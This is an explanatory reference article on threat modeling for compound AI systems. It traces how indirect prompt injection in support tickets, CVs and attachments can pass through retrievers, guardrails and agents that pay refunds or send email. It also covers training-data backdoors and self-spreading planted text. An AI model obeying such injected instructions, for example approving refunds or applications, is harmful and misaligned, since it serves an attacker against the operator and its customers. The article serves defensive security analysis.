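# How an attacker's influence passes between models in compound AI systems

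## What a compound AI system is, and what an attacker's capability means

A compound AI system joins several models, data stores and software tools so that one part's output becomes another part's input. Matei Zaharia and colleagues at Berkeley defined the term in a February 2024 post, also available on AIhub as *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024). They define it as a system that handles a task with several interacting components, which may include repeated calls to a model, retrievers that look things up, and external tools. A company assistant that searches internal files before answering and has a separate model check the answer is a compound system, but a chatbot that sends each message to one model and prints the reply is not.

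A compound AI system creates a security problem that a single model does not have. Someone who can edit one web page or file one support ticket may gain some control over a model several steps away, because the parts in between pass the text along. That control usually weakens along the way, but sometimes enough remains for the attack to succeed.

### One query, from question to refund

Imagine a shop whose support staff put questions to an internal assistant. A clerk types: how much can I refund on a damaged lamp?

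The question goes to an embedding model, which turns text or images into vectors, long lists of numbers that are closer together when their meanings are more similar. Engineers often measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The system then searches the shop's document store, which holds policies, manuals and old support tickets, cut into passages. The embedding model has computed a vector for each passage in advance. The search returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, up to a number the operator has set (fifty, say). It will usually return fifty passages even if none of them helps answer the question.

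Another model, the reranker, then scores each passage by its relevance to the question and keeps the few that score highest. The software pastes these into the language model's context, which is all the text or other data a model receives for one response. The context also holds the clerk's question and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Answering a question with retrieved documents is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

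The language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before anyone sees the answer, an output guardrail, which is a separate classifier, checks the text and can block it. In this shop, an approved answer goes to a second agent, a program built around a language model that calls tools and feeds the results back into the model's context. This agent has access to the payment system and issues the refund.

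Working designs look much like this. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) describes Enterprise RAG, an architecture for company use with separate services for embedding, reranking and generation. It has guard modules at two points, one before the software assembles the prompt and one after the model answers. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to compound systems, outlines a similar path that starts by refining the query and ends with compliance and fact checks.

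### Instructions hidden in data

When the shop's language model starts writing, its context mixes text from the developer, the clerk and whoever wrote the retrieved passages, possibly an angry customer. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in that context and the model follows them against the developer's wishes.

A prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the person using the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies the term to a user who adds instructions to more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to use the system. They alter a web page, an email or a document, and the system later pulls that text into its context while doing someone else's task.

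David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's software asks a language model to score a CV against the job requirements. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's sentence in the same stream of text, and may act on either.

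SQL injection looks like a similar problem. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written site runs them. Parameterised queries fix this by keeping the user's input apart from the command, so that the database can never execute it. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next token from the text so far, and that calculation does not separate instructions from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old class of flaw in which a program misuses its privileges on behalf of someone who has none.

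The cause is that these models mix information between positions in the context through an operation called attention, which is the same for every token, as *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) notes. Developers can put delimiters around untrusted text or label it by role, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts such marks as useful engineering practice, not as a hard security boundary. The LLMON work goes further and trains models on tagged blocks, with explicit calls that name which instruction to carry out on which data. This training may well make models better at keeping instructions and data apart, but the separation is still learned behaviour, whereas a database enforces it for a parameterised query.

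Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no such habit can be perfect. Part of their argument asks how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal vectors alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

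½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of vectors have the same distribution to 1 when they do not overlap at all. For the vectors that enter the model, some overlap is certain: the word "should" gets the same vector whether the developer or the attacker typed it. Deeper in the model, where each vector also carries traces of its neighbours, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it. Nor does a nonzero error have to be a large one. A TV of 0.98 would leave an error of 1 per cent. So the argument gives a reason not to expect perfection from the model itself, and no estimate of how often attacks succeed. It also exempts designs that enforce separation by construction, such as an external policy engine that decides which tools may run.

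Models can fail in this way without an attacker. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies harmless text that merely looks like an instruction, such as a leftover to-do note, a formatting hint or a system trace, and attributes many real failures to it.

### Capability as the attacker's power

Security analysts use "capability" to mean the degree to which an attacker can read, write or withhold an asset. An asset is anything in the system that needs protection, such as an input, an output, a dataset or a model's weights. In most writing about AI, by contrast, a capability is something a model can do, such as writing code. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel define an attacker's capability similarly, as the control or visibility that the attacker has, or could gain, over a particular asset. NIST also sorts attackers by what they control. Its categories for generative models are training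 data, query access, the model itself, and "resources", which are the documents and web pages that a model takes in while running. Indirect prompt injection requires control of resources only.

In the shop, text passes from model to model while the clerk waits, and it carries some of its writer's power with it. The models' weights don't change. Distillation also passes capabilities between models, but it does so through training. Developers train one model, often a smaller one, on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's skill.

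Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide that power into nine capabilities, two of which are needed first. Contributing to an asset means adding data to it without being able to read the rest. Influencing an asset means changing it indirectly, by changing something it depends on.

Their example of contributing concerns tool descriptions, the short texts that describe each tool to a language model. Suppose an attacker can rewrite one of these descriptions. The software then pastes it into a prompt beside a user's question, which the attacker cannot see. The attacker therefore has full control over the description but can only contribute to the prompt as a whole. This is still enough for a prompt injection.

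### Four transitions

A transition is a point where one component's output becomes another component's input. This reference starts from the list of four common transitions in the same Intel paper, published in May 2025. According to the paper, defenders need to identify transitions carefully, or they will misjudge what an attacker can do.

| Transition | What crosses | What the attacker gains, according to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues |
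|---|---|---|
| Embedding model to language model | The embedding model's output | Full control of the text going into the embedding model becomes influence over the language model's input |
| Language model to guardrail | The answer, passed on directly | The capability the attacker already had over the answer |
| RAG to language model | Retrieved documents, added to the user's prompt | The ability to contribute to the combined input |
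| Agent to agent | One agent's output, which becomes another agent's context | Not stated |

The authors conclude that an attacker's capabilities "degrade but propagate" across model boundaries. They base this on reasoning about data flows and on worked examples, and they report no experiment that measures how much capability survives each crossing. Their description of the propagated capability as "typically weaker" is a sensible default.

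In an ordinary RAG system, the list's entries for the embedding model and for RAG overlap, because the embedding model's vectors determine which documents RAG delivers. An appendix to the paper replaces "agent to agent" with a language model's output that joins later inputs as context, which would cover a single model rereading its own earlier answers. The list has no entry for the reranker, though one appears in the paper's own case study, or for the step from a guardrail to whatever acts on the approved text. A defender who checked only the four listed entries would miss both of these connections in the imaginary shop.

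In the shop, suppose a customer files a support ticket containing an instruction to approve large refunds, and the ticket is added to the document store. The customer has contributed to the store but can do nothing else to it. If the search retrieves that passage and the reranker keeps it, the customer has contributed to the language model's context. If the model follows the instruction, the customer has influenced the answer, which is also the guardrail's input. If the guardrail lets the answer through, it enters the context of an agent that can pay out money, even though the customer has never had access to that agent. The attempt can fail at any of these steps, so a defender has to measure its chance of success through the whole system as well as at each step.

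Researchers have mostly studied the parts of a compound AI system one at a time. Banerjee and colleagues argue that an attacker who combines weaknesses in different layers can succeed with less initial access than any single published attack assumes. They sketch a chain in which a prompt injection triggers a bug in a software library, the bug causes rapid, repeated memory accesses, and those accesses alter the model's weights.

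### When every part passes its check

A compound AI system can fail without an attacker, even while each of its parts looks healthy. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) opens with a RAG system that ran for eleven days before anyone noticed that its answers had got worse. Its F1 score had fallen from 0.82 to 0.59.

F1 combines precision and recall. For a written answer, precision (P) is usually the share of its words that also appear in a reference answer, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). It runs from 0 to 1 and, when precision and recall differ, falls closer to the lower one. For example, a precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.5 gives about 0.64. A score of 0.59 therefore does not mean that 59 per cent of answers were right.

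A rebuild of the search index, not an attacker, changed how the system normalised its vectors. After that, 40 per cent of the passages the search returned were irrelevant. The search still returned documents, and the language model still wrote fluent text from them. The health checks tested latency, error rates and uptime, which all looked normal.

It is doubtful that this happened to a real system. Paul and Nandy give no system, date or source for it, and do not connect it to any of the 150 incident reports they analyse. They also say the new normalisation shifted the cosine similarities. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so rescaling alone could not have done that, though the normalisation may have been of some other kind. It is safer to treat the case as an illustration.

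A better-documented incident appears later in the paper, among its anonymised company reports. A scheduled job re-indexed a document store with a new embedding model, while the system kept encoding queries with the old one. Average cosine similarity dropped from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned its usual number of passages, and the language model answered fluently from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. Paul and Nandy class 51 per cent of all 150 incidents as silent degradation, which took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The company reports come from only a few organisations, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

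A check between the parts could have caught the nine-day fault. On their own test system, Paul and Nandy put a gate between the search and the language model that requires an average similarity above 0.62, so a score of 0.41 would have failed. The same gate would do little against the customer with the planted ticket, because a passage written to match the clerk's question would score high on similarity and pass.

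## Drawing up the list of components, data flows and entry points

A check between two components helps only if someone has noticed that the two are connected, so the first task is to list the components, data flows and entry points. In Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' procedure, the defender goes through the stages of the system's life one at a time, from collecting data through training to deployment. At each stage, they list the assets and work out what different attackers, such as an insider or a remote user, could do to each one. They then write down what they assume about any asset that came from elsewhere.

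The procedure examines assets one by one but not the connections between them. A defender should add a step to find transitions by identifying which components read each output.

### A help-desk assistant

A company's customers might report faults by opening a ticket and attaching a file, such as a log or a PDF. The system splits the file's text into passages and saves them with their vectors in a document store that also holds manuals and older tickets. When an employee asks the assistant about the fault, the question sets off the same chain as at the shop: embedding model, search, reranker, language model and guardrail. If the answer passes the guardrail, a ticket agent, which can send emails through a tool, acts on it. When the ticket closes, the agent writes a summary, which goes into the document store.

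At the help desk, text that one customer uploads in March can shape a summary that the assistant retrieves for someone else in June. The shop's assistant had no return path like this.

| From | To | What crosses | Whose text or influence it may carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Document store | The attachment's text, in passages | The customer |
| Embedding model | Document store | One vector per passage | The customer |
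| Employee | Embedding model, reranker and language model | The question | The employee |
| Embedding model | Search | The question's vector | The employee |
| Document store | Reranker | Candidate passages | Customers, staff, the ticket agent |
| Reranker | Language model | The passages it selected | Customers, staff, the ticket agent |
| Developer | Language model and ticket agent | System prompts | The developer |
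| Language model | Guardrail | The answer, perhaps with the question and passages | Everyone above |
| Guardrail | Ticket agent | The approved answer | Everyone above |
| Tool's maker | Ticket agent | The email tool's description | The tool's maker |
| Ticket agent | Email tool | An address and a message | Everyone above |
| Email tool | Ticket agent | Delivery reports and error messages | The tool's maker, outside mail servers |
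| Ticket agent | Document store | A summary of the ticket | Everyone above |

A customer writes directly into only the first row, but may have some influence over seven others. Rating that influence can wait until the list is complete.

### Eight types of asset

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues sort AI assets into eight types. The right-hand column below applies them to the help desk.

| Asset type | What it includes | At the help desk |
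|---|---|---|
| Inputs | User queries, conversation history, retrieved text, tool descriptions and results | The employee's question, the selected passages, the email tool's description |
| Outputs | Generated text, error messages, requests to tools | The answer, the agent's request to send an email |
| Output details or explanations | Confidence scores, the features that affected a result, reasoning steps | The reranker's and the guardrail's scores |
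| Datasets | Raw data, encoded data, labels, metadata | The document store with its vectors, each model's training data |
| Model parameters | Weights, activations, updates | The weights of every model, including the guardrail |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Rules and thresholds | Test questions with their pass marks, alert rules |
| Validation or monitoring results | Performance reports, error analyses, warnings of drift | Test scores, logs of blocked answers |
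| Hyperparameters | Architecture, data processing, training settings | Passage length, the number of passages the reranker keeps |

An asset can change type as it moves. For example, the answer is the language model's output and the guardrail's input, and a ticket summary is the agent's output before it becomes part of a dataset. Defenders can also use the types to compare one product's list with an existing general catalogue of attacks.

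The paper makes two mistakes that matter here. Its examples of validation criteria repeat its examples of inputs almost word for word, which looks like a copying error, since elsewhere it describes the criteria as rules and thresholds. Its summary table also marks datasets as absent from deployment. That is right for training data, which a model no longer uses once it is running, but wrong for RAG collections, which the paper also counts as datasets. Customers add to the help desk's collection every day.

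Hyperparameters are worth listing because they include the method for normalising data. In their opening example, Paul and Nandy blamed a changed normalisation for eleven days of bad answers.

### Flows that are easy to miss

A diagram of the help desk would normally show the attachment, the question and the answer. It would probably leave out the email tool's description, because no user sends it. The tool's maker writes that description and may be able to change the agent's context by publishing an update, without opening a ticket or accessing the document store.

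Error messages flow both out of the system and into it. Those sent to users can reveal which software the assistant runs on, and NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* describes attackers who provoke errors for that purpose. When an email fails, the error report enters the agent's context as a tool result, and part of it may come from the recipient's mail server, which the company does not run.

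Other components act on confidence scores, even though a score cannot hold an instruction. The reranker's scores determine which passages the language model reads, so anyone who can shift a score can change what the model reads. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish such details from ordinary outputs because attacks often depend on seeing them. A score that appears in a log or on an error page therefore belongs on the list too.

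The guardrail has its own context. If it receives only the answer, the language model can reword the customer's text before it reaches the guardrail. Some designs also give the guardrail the question and the retrieved passages so that it can judge whether the passages support the answer. In those designs, the customer's exact words reach it too. The Intel paper's entry for this transition covers only the answer.

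Two components that never exchange a message can still communicate through a store that one writes to and the other reads from. NVIDIA separates the history of a single session from memory that lasts across sessions and from databases that many users share. The help desk's document store is a shared database, and the ticket agent writes to it. People easily overlook this flow because diagrams of the system tend to stop at the email. The flow also changes who appears to be the author, since the attachment entered the store as a customer's file but the summary enters as the company's own record, even if half its wording came from the attachment.

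### Who can write at each entry point

An entry point is a place where a person or an outside system can put data in. NVIDIA's account of an attacker's reconnaissance includes questions that a defender can answer before the attacker does: which routes outside data can take to a model, which tools the application can call, where the guardrails sit, and what kinds of memory the application has. At the help desk, the answers differ for customers, employees and the maker of the email tool, so the defender needs to go through the questions separately for each.

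*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) ranks entry points by the access they require, from least to most. Typing into the application comes first, since anyone can do it. The settings and vectors that a model's API exposes come next, followed by retrieval systems, web pages and databases. Training data and the training process come last, and Verma and colleagues think insiders or state agencies are the most likely attackers there.

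This ranking is a fair default for a public chatbot, but it would be wrong for the help desk. A customer there cannot type a question to the assistant but can add a document to its store by filling in a form. Defenders should therefore record the actual roles for each row of their own table before borrowing a general ranking.

Some people can interfere without sending any text. Banerjee and colleagues name six parties whom a compound system may have to trust, including the hardware's manufacturer, the platform's owner and the developers of third-party software. They also distinguish four levels of access. The lowest is remote use of the software, and the others are an administrator's control of the software, the ability to issue commands to the hardware, and physical possession of the machine. The help desk's table doesn't list a cloud administrator, who could reach everything in it. An inventory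 limited to models and prompts would omit the administrator and every software library and driver.

### Components made elsewhere

The company probably did not train its own embedding model and cannot inspect how someone else did. The most cautious assumption, that an attacker had full control of the model before it arrived, would put almost any attack in scope and give little help in deciding what to fix. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues let defenders argue for a narrower assumption based on the component's provenance, its producer's reputation, or properties of the component itself, such as wide use and study by researchers. Defenders then record the assumption as they would a weakness found in the company's own systems, with an asset, a capability and a reason.

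For the embedding model, an entry might record the assumption that nobody changed the weights after release, because the file's cryptographic hash matches the one its maker published. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. A match is good evidence that nobody tampered with the file between the maker and the company, provided the attacker could not also replace the published hash, but it is not evidence about the training data.

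Even provenance records that go all the way back have this limit. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with training so that the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a particular trigger. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker can only contribute examples to the training set, and these look harmless enough to get past the people who label them. A complete and accurate record would show those examples arriving through the normal channel.

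The paper argues that reputation matters because a large AI company's infrastructure deserves more trust than that of an anonymous account on a model-sharing site. That seems right about infrastructure, but an attacker can contribute training examples without access to the producer's infrastructure, and a large company that collects data from the public web can take in the same examples as anyone else.

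Wide use of a model gives good protection against common faults, because someone would probably have reported them. It gives much less protection against a backdoor, which only affects inputs containing a trigger that even a million users may never have typed. If the model is free to download, an attacker can also study a copy for as long as they like.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give no figures on how often any of these grounds fails, so a defender cannot turn them into a probability. Writing them down is still useful because a colleague can dispute a stated reason, and the team can see which assumptions to revisit when a producer changes hands or releases a new version.

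### Starting from attacks or from assets

Many teams work in the opposite direction and start with known attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A defender picks an attack and asks how someone could carry out each step on this product. If every step is possible, the attack is in scope. The defender then moves on to the next attack.

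That repetition takes more work as the catalogue grows. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that one project with industry partners helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. With an asset list, the defender describes the product once and compares each new attack with that description, instead of analysing the whole system again. The backdoor attack, for instance, requires an attacker to contribute to the training data and to make limited changes to the model's inputs. Customers can meet the training condition if the help desk retrains its reranker on old tickets. Otherwise, the defender judges that condition by what the company assumed about the reranker's maker.

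Ranked lists have a different weakness, which is that expert judgement and incident counts can produce different rankings. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, released a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August and tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection ranked first, but it would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against prompt injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because successful attacks are rarer than experts fear.

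For a compound system, the bottom of the list matters as well. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists vector and embedding weaknesses ninth and improper output handling tenth. Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without adequate checks, which is what happens at a badly protected transition. A team that worked down the list in order would reach it last. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that OWASP also has a separate list for agents, dating from December 2025, which covers risks such as goal hijacking. Both lists apply to the help desk, where a language model passes its output to an agent.

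NVIDIA's AI kill chain divides an attack into reconnaissance, poisoning, hijacking, persistence and impact, with a loop for agents in which one success leads to others. Its worked example resembles the help desk. An outsider's forum post enters a vector database, the system retrieves it for another user's question, and the language model prepares related documents for theft. During reconnaissance, the attacker learns that the system has an embedding model, a reranker and a language model. The example then omits the reranker and moves the post from the database into the prompt, but a defender needs to know whether the reranker would have kept the post.

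Starting from assets also misses attacks that nobody has catalogued, because the method finds attacks by matching capabilities with a catalogue. The asset list would at least show the access that made such an attack possible. It doesn't show which attacks people actually carry out, but work that starts from attacks can help with this. MITRE (2026) mapped attack patterns around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and identified chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on and that a defender might block first. ATLAS also gives teams common names for what they find. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

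Whoever draws up an asset list can also leave things out. In their case study of Enterprise RAG, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues name seven critical assets, which do not include tool descriptions, error messages or stored outputs. They argue for starting from assets and recommend combining the two approaches, but they do not test one against the other.

One way to combine them is to draw up the list from assets and then check it against known attacks, since every step of an attack has to happen somewhere in the system. NVIDIA's persistence stage, for example, requires a place where the attacker's text can be stored. A team that had left out the ticket summaries would find them by asking which outputs the help desk stores.

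## Rating the attacker's capability and carrying it across each boundary

A customer writes directly into only one of the help desk's thirteen flows. To work out what the customer can do at the other twelve, a defender needs a scale of capabilities and rules for carrying a rating from one asset to the next, both of which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues supply.

### Nine capabilities

Security analysts usually ask whether an attacker can breach an asset's confidentiality by reading it, its integrity by changing it, or its availability by withholding it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide reading and changing into four capabilities each and keep withholding as one. They also specify which weaker capabilities an attacker automatically gains with a stronger one.

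| Capability | What the attacker can do | What else it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Partially inspect | Read some of the asset | Indirectly inspect |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer something about the asset from its use or effects | Nothing |
| Monitor | See whether the system uses the asset, and how often | Nothing |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of the asset without constraint | Everything except monitor (the attacker can withhold the asset by deleting it) |
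| Make limited changes | Change some of the asset, or change it within constraints | Partially inspect, influence, indirectly inspect, contribute |
| Influence | Change the asset indirectly, through something it depends on | Indirectly inspect |
| Contribute | Add data without being able to read the rest | Influence and indirectly inspect, for the attacker's own data only |
| Withhold | Prevent access to the asset | Nothing |

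The paper calls contributing "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI", because it is enough for prompt injection and some attacks on training data.

Some entries in the right-hand column deliberately overstate the attacker's capabilities, so that defenders start with too many and strike out those that don't apply. For example, a person who can overwrite a file can't always read it first, and a customer who influences an answer that only an employee sees learns nothing from it. Starting with too many capabilities can lead to some needless analysis, but it makes defenders less likely to miss an attack because they wrongly left a capability off the list.

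### Three rules for carrying a rating onward

Under the part-to-whole rule, an attacker with a capability over one piece of an asset has some capability over the whole, typically a weaker one. For example, an attacker who can completely rewrite the tool description from earlier can only contribute to the prompt that contains it.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply this rule inconsistently. They rate arbitrary changes to a piece as the ability to contribute to the whole for tool descriptions, but for training data they rate arbitrary changes to some of the raw data as the ability to make limited changes to the dataset. The second rating is higher and implies that the attacker can also read some of the data. One workable way to choose between the ratings is to check whether the attacker can alter other people's records or only add their own.

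The dependency rule covers assets that the system derives from other assets. An attacker who can make arbitrary changes to a model's input can influence its output, and one who can make arbitrary changes to the training data can influence the trained model. Manipulated test results can influence which hyperparameters developers choose.

The output-to-input rule covers transitions between models, including the four listed at the start. If one model's output is the next model's entire input, as when a guardrail receives only the answer, the rating stays the same. If the output is only part of that input, the part-to-whole rule applies again.

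### The attachment's path through the help desk

Suppose a customer attaches a file to a ticket, and the file contains an instruction for whichever model reads it. Applying the rules in turn gives these ratings.

| Asset | Customer's capability | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Make arbitrary changes | The customer wrote it |
| Document store | Contribute | The file's passages join other people's |
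| Vectors for those passages | Influence | The embedding model computes them from the customer's text |
| Language model's context | Contribute | A passage joins the question and the system prompt, if the search returns it and the reranker keeps it |
| Answer | Influence | The answer depends on the context |
| Guardrail's input | Influence | The answer passes to it directly |
| Ticket agent's context | Influence | The approved answer joins the agent's system prompt and the email tool's description |

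Two of these steps go beyond the paper. Its dependency rule starts from an attacker who can make arbitrary changes to a model's input, while the customer can only contribute to it. Its table of implications lets a contributor influence an asset, but only the contributor's own data within it. Taken literally, that restriction would limit the customer's influence to the planted passage. The restriction isn't safe to assume for a language model, because the model mixes everything in its context, and the paper names contributing as the capability behind prompt injection.

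Their list of transitions doesn't include the step from the guardrail to the ticket agent, but the output-to-input rule covers it because the agent reads the answer the guardrail approved.

From the answer onward, every rating is "influence". The scale has no weaker grade for influence that has passed through another model, so the rating stays the same however long the chain grows. A customer whose sentence appears word for word in the answer would also get the same rating as one whose complaint only makes the answer a little more apologetic.

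### What the customer can read

So far the example has covered only what the customer can write. If the ticket agent emails the customer a reply, the defender also has to rate what the customer can read.

An attacker's ability to read spreads in the opposite direction to the data. The email is the agent's output, so the customer can infer something from it about the agent's context, the earlier answer and the passages that answer drew on, which the scale rates as being able to indirectly inspect them. If the agent quotes a paragraph from an internal manual, the customer can partially inspect the document store.

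Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the same reasoning to model theft, where an attacker indirectly inspects a model's weights by sending queries and reading the replies. They add that an attacker can sometimes upgrade such a capability. For example, an attacker who times a model's responses indirectly inspects its architecture, but if the timings match a known design closely enough, the attacker has in effect read the architecture directly. Programmers can prevent this by making the running time independent of the secret.

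A customer who can both write and read is more dangerous than the two separate ratings suggest. They can try to steer the answer towards material they want to see, read the reply, and adjust the next attachment. If they got no reply, they would have to get the wording right without seeing its effect. Even then, a change in the ticket's status might show that the system had processed the ticket, which counts as monitoring.

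### Matching the ratings against a catalogue of attacks

The defender now has a list of assets and the capabilities an attacker could have over each one. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this list the adversary's footprint and describe how to use it in three algorithms. Algorithm 1 is the overall procedure, in which the defender builds a catalogue of attacks, maps the footprint, compares the two and chooses mitigations. Algorithm 2 maps the footprint by going through the product's stages and the components it gets from elsewhere. Algorithm 3 compares the footprint with the catalogue.

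The catalogue's worked example is a backdoor attack on an image classifier that screens adverts. The attacker wants banned adverts to pass. The attack works only if some training images labelled harmless contain a trigger pattern and the attacker later puts the same pattern on a banned advert.

The paper describes an attacker tampering with training images in a public dataset, in storage, or while the training software is loading them. All of these require the ability to change existing data. The attacker could also submit harmless-looking images to a company that retrains on what it receives, which requires only the ability to contribute data. The catalogue records the weakest capability that works, so the entry lists only the ability to contribute to the training data, along with the ability to make limited changes to the running model's inputs.

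Algorithm 3 searches the footprint for a capability that satisfies each requirement. A stronger capability also counts, although the attacker may have to adapt the technique. If every requirement has a match, the attack is in scope, and the defender gets a list of the weaknesses that would allow it. Otherwise the attack is out of scope, and the defender records which requirement failed. The defender can apply a fix somewhere other than the original weakness. For a backdoor, the paper suggests checking the classifier's verdict against a second model or a different kind of sensor, which may take fewer resources than retraining.

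If the help desk retrains its reranker on old tickets, customers meet the training requirement for a backdoor, but the input requirement is harder to judge. The reranker's input is the employee's question and a passage that the customer may have written entirely. Under the part-to-whole rule, a defender could rate this as contributing to the input or, one level higher, as making limited changes to it. Contributing does not imply limited changes, so the lower rating would put the backdoor out of scope, even though a trigger inside the passage would be enough to activate it. When a defender could justify either rating, they should choose the higher one.

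Algorithm 3 also has no step that applies the three rules, so the defender must carry the ratings through the system before running the algorithm. Otherwise the customer would appear in the footprint only at the upload form.

The algorithm also pools the capabilities of everyone in the footprint. If an outside firm labels the reranker's training examples, its staff could tamper with those examples and customers could place a trigger in a passage, so the algorithm would report a possible backdoor. Neither group could carry out the attack alone, unless one of the labellers also became a customer. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend considering different attackers separately, but their pseudocode does not enforce this. Keeping a separate footprint for each attacker, and for any pair who might plausibly work together, would solve the problem.

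The algorithm also ignores order and probability. It treats reading the document store and writing an attachment as available from the start, but a customer who can read the store only through a reply can't use what they read to write their first attachment. It gives a capability that an attacker gains once in ten thousand attempts the same weight as one they always have.

An attack graph can add the order in which agents are compromised. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, a tool for mapping attacks on computer networks, to multi-agent applications. Each rule has conditions and a conclusion, which can serve as a condition of another rule. One test case is a trip planner in which a first agent reads the traveller's request, a second researches the city on the web and a third writes the itinerary. The second agent becomes exploitable only if the first has accepted an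 injected instruction, and the third gives the traveller false recommendations only if the second has been compromised.

Gandhi and colleagues also score each path by multiplying the risk scores along it, which they base on published attack success rates. Their database had 44 records, taken from three papers and their own tests, so a path's score can combine rates that researchers measured on quite different systems. The later section on measurement covers whether such a product is a good estimate. Their graph records which agent receives user input but not who can write that input. A footprint for each attacker would add that information.

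A match shows only that an attack is conceivable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) applies evidence to individual steps but not to the path as a whole. Even if every step has worked in a laboratory, the paper treats the path as hypothetical until someone observes a single attack completing it.

The case studies by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do not provide such an observation. They are qualitative, and they mostly describe capabilities as "read", "write" and "execute" instead of using the nine-part scale. For Enterprise RAG, the researchers conclude that an attacker might get past a guard module with sophisticated prompts, but they report no attempts and no success rate. The other case study, of an agent that writes Rust code, lists possible attacks in the same way. The researchers have also built software that automates the matching,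 but they give no results for it.

### Does control weaken at each boundary?

The claim that capabilities "degrade but propagate" is only partly right, even by the paper's own ranking, which puts contributing below influencing. The customer contributes to the language model's context and then influences its answer, so on that ranking the customer's capability has risen.

Experiments with attacks that spread between agents suggest that the attacker's control survives very well wherever software copies text verbatim. *AgentWorm* (2026) tracked planted text for up to five hops. When the text travelled as a fixed file or link, it stayed identical and the chains averaged more than four hops. When a model had to rewrite the text at each hop, the success rate was 0.74 per hop and the chains averaged three hops. These averages are rough because they come from ten chains per condition.

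Planted text that gets through an agent's rewriting often survives word for word. For the attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) to spread, an agent had to reproduce the planted text in documents it wrote for others. Among the documents that still carried it, 72 to 80 per cent contained an exact copy of the spreading instruction, and 60 to 80 per cent contained an exact copy of the attacker's goal. Most of the loss came from agents leaving out the planted text altogether.

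An attack can also fail because the model never reads the attacker's text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested agents that alternate between reasoning and calling tools, with an instruction placed in the result of one of the first five tool calls. Across 20 scenarios, the published log-odds correspond to 12 successes at the first position, 4 at the second, 2 at the third and none after that. Success declined mainly because many agents finished their task before they reached the instruction. The sample is small, but this explanation would apply to any agent with short tasks.

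In these results, the attacker's control usually either reaches the next model nearly intact or doesn't reach it at all. A defender should therefore rate that control assuming the text gets through, and separately estimate how likely the text is to get through. A single rating of "weaker" would combine the two and could make a rare but complete takeover look like a minor problem.

The help desk only copies the attachment's text when it extracts, splits and retrieves it and pastes it into a context, so the customer's words reach the language model unchanged. The language model is the first component that might reword them, and if it quotes the passage instead, the ticket agent receives those words too. Wherever a model may quote its sources, it is safer to assume that the attacker can contribute to the next model's context as well as influence it.

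### Control over the data and authority of the reader

The harm an attacker can do also depends on the permissions of the component that reads their text. Matsuoka argues that a model's hidden malicious behaviour may have no effect if the model has no authority to act, while a normal model that is only modestly susceptible can cause substantial harm inside software that gives it too many privileges.

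| Reader | Customer's control over what it reads | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | Arbitrary changes to the attachment's text | Compute the vectors that the search compares |
| Language model | Contribute | Read the selected passages, including other customers' tickets, and write the answer |
| Guardrail | Influence | Approve or block the answer |
| Ticket agent | Influence | Send emails in the company's name and add summaries to the document store |

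The customer has the most control over the component at the top of the table, which only turns text into numbers, and much less over the agent at the bottom, which can write to anyone. A defender who ranked these rows by control alone would put the ticket agent near the end.

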